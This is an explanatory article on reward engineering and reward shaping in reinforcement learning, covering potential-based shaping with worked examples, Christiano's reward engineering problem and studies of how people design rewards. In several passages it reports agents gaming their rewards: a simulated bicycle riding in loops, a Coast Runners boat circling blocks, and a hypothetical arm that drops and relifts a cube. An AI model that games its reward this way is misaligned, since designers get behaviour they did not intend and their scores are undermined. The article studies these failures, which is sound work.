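# Reward engineering beyond reward shaping: writing reward functions by hand and having algorithms design them

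## What is reward engineering, and how does it differ from reward shaping?

Reward engineering means producing the reward function for a reinforcement learning program. Such a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number for what it did, and adjusts itself to get a higher total in future. The reward function sets those numbers, so training pushes the program towards whatever behavior the function rewards, including behavior the designer didn't intend. Reward shaping is the narrower task of adding terms to an existing reward function, usually so that the program learns faster. Researchers often blur the two, partly because they define the terms differently and partly because a person or an algorithm can do either.

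### A robot, a cube and a reward

In one example, a robot arm has to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic.

The agent is the program that controls the arm. Many times a second it reads the state of its surroundings (the joint angles, the position of the cube) and chooses an action (a set of motor commands). Its rule for choosing is its policy. One attempt at the task is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

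$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

R is the reward function, s and a are the state and the action, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight on future rewards shrinks. The designer supplies R and γ, and the learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats this as an instance of a "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

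The simplest reward for the cube is 1 when the two-second hold is complete and 0 at every other step. With γ at 0.99, a policy that succeeds at step 50 gets a return of about 0.61 and one that succeeds at step 100 gets about 0.37, so discounting alone favours a quick lift. But this reward is sparse, meaning that it is 0 at nearly every step. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so it will almost never grip the cube, raise it to the right height and keep it there. The agent can practise for a very long time without receiving any reward that distinguishes good actions from bad ones. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, compares this to a course whose only graded assignment is the final exam. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observes that rewards exactly matching the true performance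 metric are often sparse.

A dense reward pays something at most steps. For the cube it might be

$$R = R_{reach} + R_{lift} + R_{hold}$$

where the first term grows as the gripper nears the cube, the second grows with the cube's height, and the third pays for keeping the cube at the target. Now the agent gets useful feedback within its first second of flailing. But the designer has to pick the terms, get their signs right and set their relative sizes, and *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has not yet gone through peer review, points out the price: every added proxy is another way for the reward to drift from the task.

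Suppose the arm takes ten steps a second, R_hold gives 1 for each step the cube spends at the target height, and the episode ends once the cube has stayed there for two seconds. A policy that does the job properly collects 20 from R_hold before the episode ends. A policy that holds the cube for a second and a half, lets it sag and lifts it again collects 15 each time, so two lifts earn more than doing the job properly. Discounting at 0.99 does not fix this if the pause between lifts is short. A large bonus for completion might, as might letting the episode continue after a success. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* uses the phrase "reward designing" for this process of changing what counts as reward and watching what the agent does.

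### Intention, description, reward and fitness

The sagging cube is confusing only if we use the word "goal" for all four things the designer is working with.

The intended behaviour is what the designer wants the arm to do, which here is to pick up the cube and hold it at the target height for two seconds. The task description is a sentence in ordinary language that conveys this behaviour to another person or a language model. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* the sentence is "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker", which leaves out the two seconds. The reward function is the formula that training maximises, such as the three-term sum above. Fitness is the designer's own score for the finished policy. The arm completes eight two-second holds in ten test episodes, so its fitness is 0.8.

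Singh, Lewis and Barto drew the line between reward and fitness in 2009, and most work on automated reward design rests on it. A designer cares about the arm's behaviour after training, and a reward is good if training on it yields a policy with high fitness, whatever return the agent happened to collect along the way. The policy that keeps dropping the cube has a high return and a fitness of zero. (Benchmark environments usually ship with a hand-written dense reward of their own, the reference reward. Researchers sometimes use it to train a baseline policy and sometimes to score other people's policies, so it can play either role.)

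Fitness can also fail to capture what the designer intended. If fitness is measured by success rate, an arm that jerks violently throughout a successful hold still gets a perfect score, even though it would be unsuitable for use near a patient. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward or the fitness without doing what the designer intended.

One response is to treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, rather than a final definition of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Inverse Reward Design*, where a reward function makes sense only in the context it was written for. Someone who tuned the cube reward on an empty table wasn't thinking about glasses of water, so the lack of a penalty for breaking a glass is weak evidence that the designer doesn't mind it.

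### Competing definitions

*Specification Gaming*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the broadest definition in the literature. It uses reward engineering as a synonym for reward design, the entire process of specifying a reward function, from defining the objective to adding shaping terms. Shaping is the part of that process that supplements the environment's own reward with small intermediate ones. Hahsler uses the term just as loosely in the lecture slides *Reward Engineering*, as the heading for the part of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that covers designing reward signals.

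Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) define the terms differently in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*. Their introduction divides reward design into engineering, which creates the reward function, and shaping, which modifies it afterwards. Their example of engineering is giving an agent that moves about a grid +10 for reaching the goal square and −1 for landing on any other. Shaping would then add a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Later, however, they describe engineering as "a broader set of techniques" that includes designing rewards from scratch and using other algorithms to design them, which is much closer to the textbook's usage.

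Reward shaping can change the optimal policy unless it takes a special form called potential-based shaping, in which the added term is a discounted difference of a function of state. Ibrahim and colleagues say that shaping improves learning without altering the optimal policy, but only the potential-based form guarantees that the policy stays the same. The textbook chapter describes the risk with shaping in general, which is that a badly shaped agent may optimise the shaped rewards instead of the true ones.

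Some writers use the terms even more narrowly. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) describes effective reward design as aiming to provide signals that speed up the agent's convergence to optimal behaviour, which is close to what most people mean by shaping. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* likewise groups reward design with reward shaping as aids to efficient learning. Crediting Sorg, it explains that the two blend into each other because a reward can define the task and can also lay a trail of bread crumbs that helps the agent learn it. In the cube example, the reward of 1 for a completed hold defines the task, while the rewards for reaching and lifting are bread crumbs.

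*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "reward engineering" more narrowly, to mean setting the weights of reward components by trial and error. It gives the example of grid searches for one, two and three behavioural constraints, with seven values per weight ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Full grids would contain 7, 49 and 343 combinations respectively. It concludes that reward engineering does not scale as control problems grow more complex. That is a fair conclusion about tuning weights this way, but the grid searches don't justify applying it to the textbook's broader sense of the term, which also includes methods in which an algorithm does the tuning.

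The broad sense of "reward engineering" is more useful, if only because the narrow senses leave the whole job without a name. In the broad sense, reward engineering means the same as reward design, and shaping is one technique a reward engineer might use.

### The problem for capable agents

In AI safety, the term also refers to the difficulty of rewarding agents that are becoming more general and autonomous. Daniel Dewey (2014) used it this way in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, a paper for an AAAI spring symposium. He argued that designing the reward becomes more important and harder as agents become more capable, a point Ibrahim and colleagues repeat in their survey. They conclude that alternative frameworks are needed to get such agents to "do the right thing". The cube robot has few ways to earn reward, and an engineer can watch all of them on video, but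 an agent in a complicated world has many more, only some of which its designer will have anticipated.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took the term "reward engineering" from Dewey and defined the problem more precisely. An agent, A, produces a transcript of its actions. Someone evaluates the transcript and returns a reward between 0 and 1, which A learns to maximize. To make the problem tractable, Christiano assumes that the evaluator can call a second agent, H, any number of times, and that H is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The problem is to design the evaluation so that A's best strategy is to make good decisions too.

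Even with that much help, he finds problems with each approach he considers. H could grade A's behaviour. But if A is asked to draw an original picture, it could alter an existing one instead. A needs to look at only one picture to do this, while H would have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect it. H could demonstrate the task for A to copy. But suppose H stacks blocks quickly and topples the tower one time in a hundred, while A is clumsier and topples it every time at that speed. A should stack slowly, which H never demonstrates. Or an algorithm could infer a reward function from H's behaviour, but if H only builds perfect towers, that behaviour doesn't show whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, wobbly one.

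This problem differs from the one in the robotics papers, where an engineer can count successful holds and use the count as a fitness measure. Christiano is concerned with open-ended settings that have no simple goal, so no such measure is available and the evaluation itself has to be designed. Arbital's *Reward engineering*, a shorter post from his blog on AI control, applies the name to a family of techniques that replace an objective that is hard to optimise with a proxy defined by another machine learning system. One of its proposals is to train a model to predict human judgments and use the predictions as the reward when real judgments are too expensive.

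More recent writing on the same worry sometimes uses the term "reward function design". *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls for research on the subject, arguing that reinforcement learning agents may yet be the path to artificial general intelligence. Its companion post, *Reward Function Design*, discusses which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power, and suggests that human social instincts are evidence that such functions exist.

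### What gets designed, and who designs it

Much of the confusion between reward engineering and reward shaping comes from treating two independent questions as one. The first is whether the designer is producing an extra term for an existing reward or the whole function. The second is whether the designer is a person or an algorithm. There are examples of every combination. The textbook chapter notes that shaping methods often assume terms hand-crafted by a subject expert, so it is easy to mistake "shaping" for the manual craft and "automated reward design" for its successor.

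| | A person designs it | An algorithm designs it |
|---|---|---|
| **An added term** | A distance term for a robot arm, which guides the arm towards its target | LIRPG, which learns an extra reward on top of the task's own |
| **The whole function** | The grid-world reward: +10 for the goal, −1 for any other square | Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward as code |

LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Reward for Policy Gradient) keeps the task's original reward and learns a second, intrinsic reward alongside it. Each policy update uses the return from both together. This is automated shaping in the sense that an algorithm supplies the added term, but the update does not restrict that term to the potential-based form, so the guarantee about optimal policies does not apply.

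Titles are a poor guide to whether a method is reward shaping or broader reward engineering. For example, Text2Reward has "Reward shaping with language models" in its full title, but it uses a language model to generate entire reward programs.

The distinction between the rows can be hard to draw. An engineer who starts from the sparse reward for a completed hold and adds rewards for reaching and lifting has shaped it. Another engineer might write the same formula with no earlier reward in mind, and has then designed a whole function. The first engineer can ask whether the additions changed which policies are best under the original reward. The second has no original reward to compare against, so has to train a policy and judge its behaviour.

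### How an algorithm can produce a reward

The right-hand column of the table covers several kinds of method. The most direct is search, which generates candidate rewards, trains a policy under each, measures the fitness of the resulting policies and keeps the reward that produced the fittest one. A search over the cube reward might only vary the weights on reaching, lifting and holding, or it might try different formulas. Each candidate requires a training run, and the quality of the search is limited by how well the fitness measure ranks the candidates.

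Inference from people, or reward learning, doesn't require a formula for success. Someone guides the arm through a few good lifts, or watches pairs of clips and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function that would explain those demonstrations or choices. The method relies mainly on human attention rather than computing time, and people can judge only what they can see. Contact force, for instance, is hard to judge from a video.

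Language models that can program can also write the reward function as code, using a task description and information about the environment. Eureka combines this with search by training policies under several of the model's candidates and feeding the results back for revision. The fitness measure still matters a great deal because the task description may leave out details. For the cube task, "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker" doesn't specify how long the hold should last, so the model has to choose a duration. If it chooses half a second, the code will run without errors, but a fitness measure that counts two-second holds will reveal the mistake.

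## When does a shaping term leave the task unchanged?

When a reward is sparse, shaping adds smaller rewards that the agent can learn from before its first success, such as a reward for getting the cube off the table. A University of Queensland textbook chapter calls these "fake" rewards, which is fair because the designer doesn't value them for their own sake. But the learning algorithm maximises the sum of the fake and real rewards, without distinguishing between them.

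### A bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the problem with a simulated bicycle. Their agent first had to learn to stay upright, a task Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only reward signal was a punishment for falling over. The agent fell about 500 times, on average, before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

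In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) also had the agent ride to a goal while keeping its balance. The goal was a kilometre away, too far for an untrained agent to reach by riding at random, so they added a reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

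A bicycle riding in a circle moves towards the goal for about half of each lap. If it is rewarded for that half and not penalized for the other, it gains reward on every lap. *Specification Gaming* describes the same failure in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where the designers gave a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat kept circling and hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race.

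### The same mistake in four cells

A corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The shortest path reaches cell 3 on the third step, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81, while wandering forever has a return of 0.

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step to the right. Walking straight to the goal is worth

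$$0.5 + 0.9(0.5) + 0.81(0.5 + 1) \approx 2.17$$

Going back and forth between cells 0 and 1 earns the bonus on every other step:

$$0.5\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.63$$

So the agent never finishes. It can do a little better still by taking two steps right and then oscillating between cells 1 and 2, for a return of about 2.87. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives his audience nearly the same puzzle, using a grid where each move towards the goal earns a reward of 1 and any other move earns 0. With no discounting, the return is just the number of moves towards the goal, and he asks whether an agent that maximises it will ever stop.

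### Paying for position instead of movement

The standard repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lacked a particular form. In that form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the added term for moving from s to s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

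The agent trains on R + F. By the theorem, exactly the same policies are optimal under R + F as under R, even if Φ is poorly chosen.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid locomotion, contrasts potential-based shaping with "direct" shaping, which adds the value of Φ to the robot's reward at every step. A robot that holds a good posture keeps receiving reward under direct shaping, whereas the potential-based form rewards it only for improving its posture.

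The proof adds up F over an episode, discounting as usual. Each state in the middle of the episode appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters it and once with a minus sign when the agent leaves. The two cancel, which leaves only the ends of the sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode runs forever and Φ is bounded, the factor γᵀ drives the first term to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets Φ to 0 in every terminal state, which also makes the first term zero. In both cases the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this subtraction is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking.

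The argument works from any state. Q\*(s,a) is the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its value under shaping as Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state can't change which action is best.

In the corridor, let Φ(s) = 0.5s for cells 0 to 2 and Φ(goal) = 0. The two schemes then pay as follows.

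| Step | Original reward | Bonus for moving right | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 → goal | 1 | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |

One trip from cell 0 to cell 1 and back now earns 0.45 − 0.9(0.5) = 0, so oscillating forever is worth 0. Walking to the goal earns 0.45 + 0.9(0.40) + 0.81(1 − 1) = 0.81. Both values are the same as without shaping, because Φ(0) is 0. The agent still gets extra reward for its first two steps, but the shaping term of −1 on reaching the goal cancels it after discounting.

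From cell 1, shaping lowers the value of walking from 0.9 to 0.4 and the value of oscillating from 0 to −0.5. Both fall by 0.5, so walking is still better by 0.9.

### Details that break the guarantee

The γ in the formula is easy to leave out. If the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, a trip from cell 0 to cell 1 and back adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the return, so the agent again gains slightly from looping.

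Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode matters too. Suppose a second exit opens next to cell 0 that gives no reward but has a potential of 1. Leaving through it earns the agent 0.9, more than the 0.81 for walking to the goal, so the agent takes that exit instead. An episode that stops at a time limit needs a similar correction, because the potential of the agent's last state would otherwise stay in the sum.

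*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that every step around a loop can give a positive shaping reward, so it is too strong to summarise the theorem, as people sometimes do, by saying that a loop earns none. For example, if cells 0, 1 and 2 each have a potential of −1, every step that stays in the corridor earns a shaping reward of 0.1. An agent that never leaves collects 1 in total. An agent that walks to the goal also collects 1 in shaping reward, most of it on the last step, but it gets the goal's own reward too.

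### Is the potential form the only safe one?

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) also has a converse, which is narrower than people tend to remember. It calls the potential form necessary in the sense that, without further assumptions about the task, any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies, except for rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor. Course slides from Brown University (2024) say that for any shaping term without this form, there is some environment where the term leads to a suboptimal policy. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* add that this assumes someone can choose the environment's dynamics freely.

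A designer working with one particular environment may therefore be able to use a shaping term that isn't potential-based. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.05 for each step right doesn't have the potential form, but walking to the goal is still the best policy. It is worth about 0.95, while the best policy that never finishes is worth about 0.29. If the goal's reward is cut from 1 to 0.1, walking to the goal is worth only about 0.22, so the same bonus keeps the agent in the corridor. A potential-based term would preserve the optimal policy for either goal reward, so the designer wouldn't need to check. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by working out, for a given task, the full set of transformations that preserve its optimal policies.

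### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. The Queensland chapter states that potential-based shaping can shorten or lengthen training, depending on Φ. In its demonstration on a 15 by 12 grid, early training episodes were shorter with a potential based on distance to the goal than without shaping. But the chapter also has a small grid with a −1 square just below the goal, where the same kind of potential favours one square over a neighbour that is worth more, because distance doesn't reflect the penalty.

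Learning is fastest when the potential Φ is V\*, the return that an optimal policy would get from each state. In the corridor, V\* is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 2. With these values as Φ, every step towards the goal has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every step away from it has a negative shaped reward, so an agent can act optimally by looking only one step ahead. However, a designer who could write down V\* would not need reinforcement learning.

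Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping with a fixed Φ is equivalent to leaving the reward unchanged and using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of each state's value. A good estimate saves time. The equivalence also helps explain why a bad potential wastes exploration only until experience corrects it, and doesn't change the optimum.

How long the correction takes depends on the task. In a maze, a reward based on straight-line distance can draw an agent into a dead end right beside the goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites maze experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) in which a reward based on shortest-path distance worked better than one based on simple distance. However, computing the shortest path requires a map, and a designer who has a map has already solved much of the problem.

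A second gap is that the theorem preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward the designer started with, including a bad one. *medR* (2026) raises this objection to potential-based shaping for treatment policies learned from clinical data, where the base reward is mortality. Strict invariance is desirable there only if mortality already defines ideal care. A reward that counts only survival doesn't distinguish a patient who recovers fully from one who leaves hospital with failing kidneys, and potential-based shaping would not correct this. *medR* still uses potential functions as indicators of a patient's health, but it uses them to engineer the reward and so gives up the guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

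Finally, there is the agent itself. Knox notes that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, one of which is a "tabular" learner, meaning one that stores a separate value for every state. A neural network trained for a limited time is a different thing. The subtraction of Φ(s₀) still applies to every policy it might represent, so shaping doesn't reorder them, but the network may never get near the top of the ranking. Where it stops depends on which experiences it gathers and how noisy its updates are, and shaping affects both. A robot that sees only the nearest walls might find that two corridors look identical while Φ pays it differently in each, which makes the shaping reward look like noise. (A limited agent may even do best on a reward that differs from its designer's fitness measure.)

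How much this matters also depends on the learning algorithm. About twenty years after the Copenhagen experiments, Le and colleagues trained a single agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target without shaping.

In practice, many designers don't seek the guarantee. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which Knox co-wrote, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found shaping in 13 of them. The shaped rewards penalised behaviour such as straying from the centre of the lane, changing lanes and, in one case, having the turn signal on. The review exhaustively characterised eight of the 13 papers. None of the eight used a recognised safe method, discussed whether its shaping was safe or explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward.

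Knox prefers that people write a reward for only the outcomes they want and add any shaping as a separate function. This takes little effort and lets the engineer plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping, as the bicycle agent did when it rode in loops.

### Learning how far to trust a shaping reward

A designer with a plausible shaping term still has to decide how much weight to give it. Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference in 2020, handed that decision to an algorithm. The agent trains on

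$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

where r is the true reward, f is the shaping reward that the designer supplied, and z is a learned weight that can differ for every state and action. The weight can grow, shrink to zero or turn negative.

Learning happens on two levels. The lower level adjusts the policy to collect more of the combined reward, and the upper level adjusts the weight z so that the resulting policy collects more of the true reward alone. Because z affects the true reward only by changing the policy, the upper level needs an estimate of how the policy would respond to a different weight. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives z to the policy as an extra input, so that its influence can be calculated directly. The second differentiates through the latest policy update. The third also carries forward the effects of earlier updates, which takes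 more computation.

One test of the method used cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole from falling. The true reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. The shaping reward was 0.1 for pushing in the direction of the lean, which helps keep the pole up. In the version with discrete pushes, the standard algorithm PPO levelled off at about 170 steps out of a possible 200. The method got close to 200, but so did simply adding the shaping reward at full strength, since learning a weight helps little when the shaping reward is already good.

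They then reversed the advice, penalizing the agent by 0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Simply adding this advice to the reward did badly throughout 1.2 million training steps. So did a method that converts any supplied reward into potentials, which illustrates how little the potential form helps with speed. In the version with continuous pushes, two of the three learned-weight variants reached about 180 steps, roughly what PPO had managed without the bad advice, and the third reached 130. The learned weights had become negative, which in effect reversed the bad advice.

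In the same paper, however, a baseline with one learned weight for all states was faster and better than the full method in the continuous task, both when the advice was uniformly good and when it was uniformly bad. The full method did better than the baseline when Hu and colleagues made the advice good for a pole leaning right and bad for a pole leaning left. So the case for state-by-state weights depends on having advice of mixed quality. Human advice may well usually be mixed, but the mixture in this test was artificial.

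The term zf doesn't have the potential form, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. The upper level protects the task because it optimizes only the true reward, and Knox counts this kind of arrangement as safe. But the upper level needs some true reward to learn from. In cartpole, every fall provides some, and a beginner falls constantly. In a maze with a single distant reward, the upper level would have nothing to learn from until the agent first reached that reward.

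### A second agent that places the rewards

Hu and colleagues' method starts from a shaping reward that someone has already written. ROSA, introduced in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021), builds one from scratch during training. It uses two agents, a Controller that does the task and a Shaper that observes the same states and decides where to add reward to the Controller's training signal, and how much.

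At each state the Shaper first makes a yes-or-no choice about switching the extra reward on. If it does, it picks a number c at each step, and the Controller receives

$$\hat F_t = c_t - \gamma^{-1} c_{t-1}$$

on top of the task's own reward. Discounting multiplies this by γᵗ, which turns it into γᵗcₜ − γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁, and the terms cancel in pairs as they did for potentials. ROSA also sets c to 0 at the switching points so that nothing is left over, much as a designer sets Φ to 0 at the goal. Mguni and colleagues claim on this basis that the Controller's optimal policy stays the same.

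The Shaper's reward has three parts: the Controller's reward, a fixed penalty each time the Shaper switches the extra reward on, and a bonus when the Controller visits a state it has rarely seen. The penalty pushes the Shaper to add reward only in states where it helps, so the Shaper has much less to learn than the Controller. Many exploration methods instead give such a novelty bonus directly to the agent doing the task, which can end up seeking novelty for its own sake.

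Mguni and colleagues report that ROSA outperformed earlier shaping methods in tasks with sparse rewards. ROSA spares the designer from writing a shaping function, but the designer still supplies the task reward, the form of the novelty bonus and the set of numbers the Shaper may choose from.

### Potentials from language models

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to help supply Φ. The theorem holds for any Φ, so errors in the model's output can slow training but can't make a bad policy optimal. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time, so the method can keep improving Φ throughout training. Rewards that a language model writes as free-form code usually lack this guarantee, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges of its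 own rewards.

Researchers who train language models to act over many steps have used the formula more loosely. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers tasks such as web navigation, argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely tractable in large environments because the true potentials are unknown, and it gives up the guarantee in exchange for a denser signal. But the guarantee doesn't depend on knowing the true potentials. It holds for any difference of potentials with the right discount and the right handling of the end of an episode, although finding a useful potential is hard.

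*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. Ideally, the potential would track how promising the proof is so far, so the shaping term would be positive while the steps are valid, negative at the first error and zero after that. The true value of a half-finished proof isn't available, so the paper uses this only as a description of a good signal and claims no formal guarantee. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, then uses the change in potential from one turn to the next to decide which of an agent's turns deserve credit for the outcome.

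## What goes wrong when people write rewards by trial and error?

People who write a reward function by hand usually work by trial and error rather than deriving it. They choose some terms, guess the weights, train an agent, watch what it does, change whatever looks wrong and train again. Knox describes this as a four-step loop, with choosing a learning algorithm as a separate step. That choice matters more than most designers probably expect.

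Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had written. All had written it within the past year, half of them for a robotics task. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Fifteen had started from intuition about how the agent would learn, and fifteen from someone else's reward (they could choose more than one answer). To judge a draft, 18 watched the trained agent, while only two scored example episodes. Seven had changed the reward because the agent had found a loophole, and thirteen because the agent had stopped improving while still performing poorly.

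The most common reason for editing the reward was to help the agent learn, which is the purpose of reward shaping. But these designers usually have only one reward formula, so any edit that helps the agent learn may also change what it is learning to do.

### A grid world with food and water

Booth and colleagues studied how trial and error affects rewards using Hungry–Thirsty, a small grid world from the 2009 work in which Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for rewards by computer. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which returns with 10% probability at each later step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

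A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back. The designer sets only four numbers, the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Rewards of [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order, match the fitness measure exactly.

### Rewards that suit one learner

In the computational experiment, Booth and colleagues set each of the four numbers to one of nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded the combinations that obviously reward the agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores a value for every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by fitness summed over the whole of training, so slow learning lowered a function's rank. They then changed one setting, repeated the training and compared the two rankings.

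The rankings hardly agreed, so a reward that is good for one learner is not necessarily good for another. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the stored values). The 0.11 is the cleaner evidence because the learning rate does not affect which policy is optimal, whereas the discount factor can.

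One reward gave −1 in every condition except "neither", where it gave 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained on this reward averaged about 47 steps per episode without hunger when γ was 0.8, but about six when γ was 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that people had written by hand and trained agents on them with four algorithms. The correlations between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the algorithm DDQN reached a total fitness of 232,055 over training, while A2C reached 107. This example was picked for its large gap, and such gaps tend to shrink on a retest. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a ninefold difference.

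Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Overfitting also casts doubt on comparisons between algorithms. If a researcher tunes a reward while working with one algorithm, and a second algorithm then does worse on the same reward, the second algorithm may be worse, or the reward may suit the first.

### Thirty people and four numbers

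The 107 rewards came from a study of 30 people at four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert. Each person had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and anyone whose agent finished in the top ten got a $10 bonus. The first 12 struggled with a 36-cell grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 16-cell grid.

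Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether its fitness matched that of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. It matched for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had written a reward that, in at least some layouts, gave the highest return to behaviour they didn't want.

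Many had also overfitted. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. However, the test was generous, because the earlier reward only had to win by 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, and could do so under any of the three algorithms, even one the participant had never used. The 53% figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a choice of algorithm.

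### Rating states one at a time

The participants talked aloud as they worked, and 83% of them described ranking the four conditions from best to worst and giving each a number to match. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty best (1), followed by being only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35), and both hungry and thirsty (−1).

Each number looks sensible alone, but the agent maximises their sum. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid. On a fairly lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, gets thirsty and walks back. Ignoring discounting, it earns

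$$9(0.3) + 10(1) + 9(-1) = 3.7$$

over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns about 0.3 per step and never eats.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

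Almost all of them (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. For two of the four algorithms in the computational test, [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best of the 107 rewards. The study covers one toy task with a known fitness measure, so the percentages may not hold in robotics. But a designer who overlooks how reward accumulates when setting four numbers is unlikely to handle it better when setting twenty.

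### Driving rewards that favour a crash

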